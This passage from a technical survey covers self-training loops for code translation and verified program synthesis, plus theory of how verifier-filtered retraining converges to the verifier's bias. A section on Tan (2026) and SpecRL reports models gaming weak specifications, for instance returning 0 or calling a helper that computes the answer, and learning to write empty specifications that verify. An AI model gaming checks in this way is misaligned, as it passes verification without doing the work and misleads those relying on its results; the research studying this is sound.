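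Starting from the AlphaVerus translations, the model reached a pass@1 of 65.6% on those problems, averaged over five runs. Training on every solution, verified or not, gave 31.8%. Using 1,000 new specifications in a single round gave a pass@1 of 21.0%, while splitting them across five rounds gave 42.3%. Each round restarted from the original model, so the gain cannot come from training steps carried over from earlier rounds.

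A sound verifier was not enough when the model had few problems to practise on. On the 78 MBPP problems, repeated fine-tuning without new specifications reached only 3.8%, compared with 6.5% for AlphaVerus's prompting method without its tree search, though the comparison isn't exact because the prompting method had 50 examples to draw on. Adding new specifications to the fine-tuning loop raised its result to 36.8%.

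Reinforcement learning has produced clearer signs of drift towards weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with Dafny specifications. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. Altering the specification or using a known bypass earned nothing. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while the reward on training problems kept rising.

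Tan inspected the outputs for five held-out problems and found that many exploited the specifications they had been given. One specification required only a non-negative answer, so the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Outputs also became shorter and more repetitive. Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward came from such shortcuts, but they do show that forbidding changes to a specification doesn't prevent them if the specification was weak from the start.

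Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. On held-out problems from this set, the reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The reward on training problems fell too, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. A later version used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts with the verifier's feedback. At the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the held-out problems, close to its best of 32.5%. The model size, number of attempts and use of feedback all changed at once, so it's unclear which prevented another collapse.

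*SpecRL* (2026) addresses a related problem in training models to write specifications. An empty specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one whose proof fails, so the model may learn to write empty ones. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for trivial specifications. As in SAFE, tests also help judge whether a specification rules out wrong results.

A proof verifier also doesn't keep the training data varied. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) counted how often verified programs used 20 features of Verus. In real systems, 16 of these features each appeared in more than 0.5% of programs, compared with four in SAFE's data and five in AlphaVerus's. The paper's own loop, VeruSyn, started from SAFE's data and had a model write new programs along with their specifications and proofs. Duplicates increased so quickly that the loop ended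 each round of free generation once 95% of the latest 500 programs repeated earlier ones. To cover more features, Verus experts wrote nearly 1,000 seed programs based on the language's tutorial, and the model generated thousands of variations on each.

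## What theory predicts for repeated training on filtered outputs

Most of the loops described so far stopped within about five rounds, too early to show where they would end up. Mathematical models can follow a loop for any number of rounds, but only for learners much simpler than a code translator. In these models, repeated training on filtered output moves the learner towards whatever the filter favours. The learner's errors can fall for several rounds and then rise again.

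### Training without a filter

Model collapse is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Each new model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output, so it inherits that model's errors and adds some of its own. Rare cases disappear and the output becomes less varied, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes.

Keeping the earlier data can keep the error from growing. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story grew with each round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. Equally large collections of purely generated stories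 only slowed the increase, so the larger amount of data wasn't the main reason. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data are replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee, under a stated condition, to batches in which the share of real data shrinks.

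Keeping old data limits the damage from repeated training, but it doesn't make the model better than it was at the start. The model can improve only if the loop gets outside information, which a filter can supply.

### A filter with a centre

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, added a filter to linear regression. The true relationship is y = x·θ* + ξ, where x is a list of input numbers, θ* is the list of true coefficients, and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Real data give a first estimate of θ*. Each round uses the current estimate to generate new values of y, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and fits a new estimate to them alone.

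The verifier's knowledge takes the form of a ball with centre θ_c and radius r, and the truth lies somewhere inside it. The verifier accepts a pair (x, y) if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it stricter. The learner sees only which values the verifier accepts, just as a translation loop sees only passes and failures.

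After one round, the average squared error is the sum of three parts:

synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias.

The synthetic variance comes from using a finite number of generated values, and it shrinks as that number grows. The verification variance is the variation that remains from random sampling of the original real data. Filtering reduces it by removing values far from the centre, whether the first estimate was too high or too low. The verification bias is the squared distance between the average new estimate and the truth, and an off-centre filter increases it.

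Suppose a model estimates a single number whose true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts values within 1.4 of its centre. An estimate from 100 real values has an average squared error of 0.010. If the verifier's centre is also 0, one round with 800 accepted values cuts the error to about 0.003. If the centre is 0.3, the same round raises the error to about 0.026. With only 10 real values, however, the error starts at 0.10 and the off-centre verifier roughly halves it, so a flawed verifier can still improve a poor model.

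Yi and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 describes what happens after k rounds:

E‖θ̂ₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ̂₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. Here θ̂ₖ is the estimate after k rounds, E is the average over random samples, p is the number of coefficients, and nⱼ is the number of accepted values per coefficient in round j. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strict the filter is. The first term on the right is the starting distance from the centre, which shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The second is the noise from finite samples, which disappears if the samples keep growing.

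The truth, θ*, doesn't appear in the formula. With enough rounds and enough data, the estimate converges to the verifier's centre, wherever that is.

### A gain followed by a reversal

The filter in the single-number example has ρ = 0.5, so with unlimited samples each round at least halves the distance to the centre. The table shows the case where this distance exactly halves each round, with the truth at 0 and the centre at 0.3. It also shows the share of values generated from each estimate that the verifier would accept.

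| Round | Estimate from −1 | Error | Accepted | Estimate from +1 | Error | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 54% | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 75% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 81% |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 82% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 84% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 84% |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 84% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 84% |

The estimate that starts at −1 passes close to the truth on its way to the centre, so its error almost disappears after two rounds and then rises to 0.3. The estimate that starts at +1 approaches the centre from the opposite side, so its error falls steadily and levels off at 0.3.

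In both cases the verifier accepts a growing share of the output, even while the first estimate gets worse. A stricter filter wouldn't prevent the reversal. One that accepts only values within 1 of the centre has a ρ of about 0.29, so training reaches the same wrong answer sooner.

If the filter rejects values on only one side, the estimate has no centre to converge to. For example, when the filter rejects only values that are too high, the average accepted value is always below the current estimate, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually falls below any limit.

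Scores can also be misleading without any noise. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise a program's score under a time limit while lowering its score without one. For example, an update might make the program fail two tasks it used to solve too slowly to count, but solve a new one within the limit. The paper recommends occasionally evaluating with a longer time limit, which is similar to scoring a translation model on independent tests.

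### What happened in experiments

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression for 60 rounds, with samples growing from 100 to 5,500. When the verifier's centre was a distance of 1 from the truth, the estimate converged to that centre, and it converged faster with stricter filters. With an unbiased verifier, filtered training kept the error lower than unfiltered training did. These results confirm the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of model.

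They then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored the output, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly.

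The verifier in the best run was trained on 60,000 real images, so it had far more information about digits than the generator did. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

For the same kind of generator, a different measure did reverse. The negative ELBO, a loss based on how well the model accounts for real images, improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed the speed but hardly affected the end point, as the theorem predicts. Meanwhile, the FID kept improving. The verifier favored realistic-looking digits, so whether the later rounds made the generator better or worse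 depends on the measure, much as it does for the `np.int32` translation of the factorial function.

The third experiment used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the loop kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Test scores rose and then levelled off, while without the filter they stayed near their starting value. But Yi and colleagues used the same measure of word overlap to filter the summaries and to score the model, so the experiment couldn't show whether the summaries got worse in other ways.

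### How many wrong answers a check can let through

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate a verifier has to be. They studied a model that sorts items into two classes and learns from generated labels, a share p of which are wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, training succeeds completely if p is below

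p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and fails completely if p is above it. At this breakdown point, the kept data contain equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

If a check keeps every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the limit p* on the generator's error rate is 0.91, so training can succeed even when the generator is wrong nine times out of ten. In the earlier purity calculation for translations, 95% of the candidates for a hard program were wrong, which is above this limit. The average p across all problems can be below the limit even when p for the hard ones is above it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms with human experts that the share of false accepts rises with the number of attempts a problem needs before one passes.

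Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices, and the best of 50 candidates was that close for 60.4%. When the model chose among the 50 itself, accuracy was only 19.2%. New models trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while those trained on perfectly filtered answers were almost twice as accurate as the original. With an imperfect filter, new models beat the original once p* reached about 0.65, which means keeping all the good answers and about half of the bad ones. Taken literally, the formula would have required a stricter filter, because roughly 80% of the original model's answers were wrong.

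More data doesn't always help when the verifier is weak. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 examples selected by a weak verifier gave better results than training on more of them. A stronger model wasn't always a better verifier, either. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than the fine-tuned Llama-2 generator, but selecting training data with Llama-3 worked no better than choosing it at random.

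In the two-class model, correct labels can outweigh wrong ones because both concern the same simple boundary between classes. This simplification matters for code translation, where errors can be concentrated in one operation. Even if 90% of the kept pairs are correct, most of the rest may mishandle negative integer division, and correct pairs that don't involve that operation won't offset those errors.

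### What a pass-or-fail filter leaves behind

Tests don't measure distance from an ideal program, so another model describes them better than a ball does. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which people pick their favourite from several outputs. Each output x has a reward r(x), and people choose it with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If only the chosen outputs become training data, the average reward rises to the highest level that the starting model could reach. The final distribution is

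p_∞(x) = p₀(x) / P₀(top reward)

for outputs with the highest reward, and zero for all others. Here p₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gave to x, and P₀(top reward) is its total probability of writing a top-reward output.

Suppose a translation loop gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. All passing translations get the same, highest reward, so the loop keeps them in their original proportions. For example, suppose the starting model translates Java's averaging function as `(a + b) / 2` 60% of the time, `(a + b) // 2` 30%, and `int((a + b) / 2)` 10%. If no test has a negative odd sum, the last two pass, and the loop ends with 75% `//` and 25% `int`. The share of translations that round correctly rises from 10% to 25% and stays there.

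In this model, lenient tests can limit improvement, but they can't make the translations of a given program worse. If every correct translation passes, removing some of the wrong ones can only raise the share that is correct. A decline like the one in TransCoder-ST's fourth round therefore needs another cause. The training tests may reject the translation that the benchmark counts as correct, as happened with the factorial function. Training may also favour one passing form over another, as in TransCoder-ST, which kept only the highest-ranked passing candidate.

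Ferbach and colleagues also showed that a filter can narrow a model's output without being designed to. They trained an image generator on ten classes of images and kept the samples that a classifier was most confident about. The reward didn't specify any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and over ten rounds the classes became increasingly unequal. Mixing real images into every round kept the proportions roughly even while the reward rose. C++ templates may have spread in TransCoder-ST's output in a similar way.

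### When the tester changes too

These models all use a fixed filter, as TransCoder-ST did. MuSL's Tester instead trains on inputs from translations that passed, so the filter changes each round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a similar situation in which people's tastes shift towards whatever a model shows them. Without outside data, the loop can settle on any of many outcomes, and an output with a large enough early lead eventually dominates. The loop always reaches the same outcome if every round includes enough outside data.

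The single-number example shows why the starting point matters more when the filter moves. Suppose that in each round the estimate moves halfway to the centre, and the centre then moves a fifth of the way towards the new estimate. The two meet at 0.08 if the estimate starts at −1, and at 0.42 if it starts at +1. With a fixed filter, the estimate would have ended at 0.3 from either start.

The comparison with MuSL is loose because MuSL's Tester writes inputs rather than supplying preferences, and the original program still determines the correct output. As the Tester changes, it can stop generating inputs that cover an unusual case, but the correct output for that case stays the same.

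### How well the theory fits code translation

Yi and colleagues' theorem depends on averaging, but Python programs have no average that the loop could settle on. The programs that pass the tests, some correct and some not, are scattered with no natural centre. The closest equivalent to a quantity that can be averaged would be a habit that varies by degree, such as how often the model writes `np.int32`, but no one has shown that such habits follow the theorem.

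The theorem also assumes that every coefficient gets the same number of accepted values, so easy inputs can't crowd out hard ones. Sheen and Zhou (2026) dropped this assumption in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Their verifier compares each answer with the exact truth and accepts it if it falls within a set margin. When the model's answers vary little and its own errors exceed the margin, the filter mostly selects questions the model already answers well. Tightening the margin then barely reduces the errors the model started with. This could help explain why MuSL's model left out function arguments about as often after three rounds as before training. Sheen and Zhou also found that a stricter filter can increase the error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, because fewer examples remain.

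Another difference between MuSL and the theory is that MuSL's training targets are always original programs. The theory describes a model that learns to reproduce its own filtered output, which is closer to what TransCoder-ST does.

The observed curves resemble the theoretical ones, but almost any smooth curve would fit, because nobody has measured where the verifier's centre lies for a translation tester. Depending on that centre and on where the model starts, the theory allows steady improvement, a plateau, a reversal or an immediate decline. TransCoder-ST's scores rose and then fell, like the error of the estimate that started at −1, while the number of accepted translations kept growing. MuSL's scores levelled off, like the estimate that started at +1.

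TransCoder-ST's curve also matches the theory less closely in its details. The theory predicts that each round moves the estimate less than the one before, so a score that has almost levelled off should fall gradually. TransCoder-ST's score instead fell sharply in its fourth round, after two rounds of small gains. The discrepancy and the resemblance could each be due to chance.

A plateau is even weaker evidence of a biased check, because it can happen without one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, studied loops in which the verifier is always right. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more training data, but with a limited number of questions per round, the performance the theory can guarantee levels off below a perfect score. With unlimited samples, one round would be enough, because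 the new model would write only correct answers. In Yi and colleagues' regression, training takes many rounds even with a perfect verifier, because the learner adds the same random noise each time it generates data. A language model is closer to Liu and colleagues' model in this respect, because it can learn to stop writing rejected answers.

A more demanding test would be to run the same loop from several different starting models. If Yi and colleagues' theorem applies, a fixed tester should bring them all to the same final score, and a stricter tester with the same blind spots should bring them there faster. MuSL's results are only weak evidence of the first effect, because its two main models both started and finished within half a point of each other, and the benchmark separates good models poorly.
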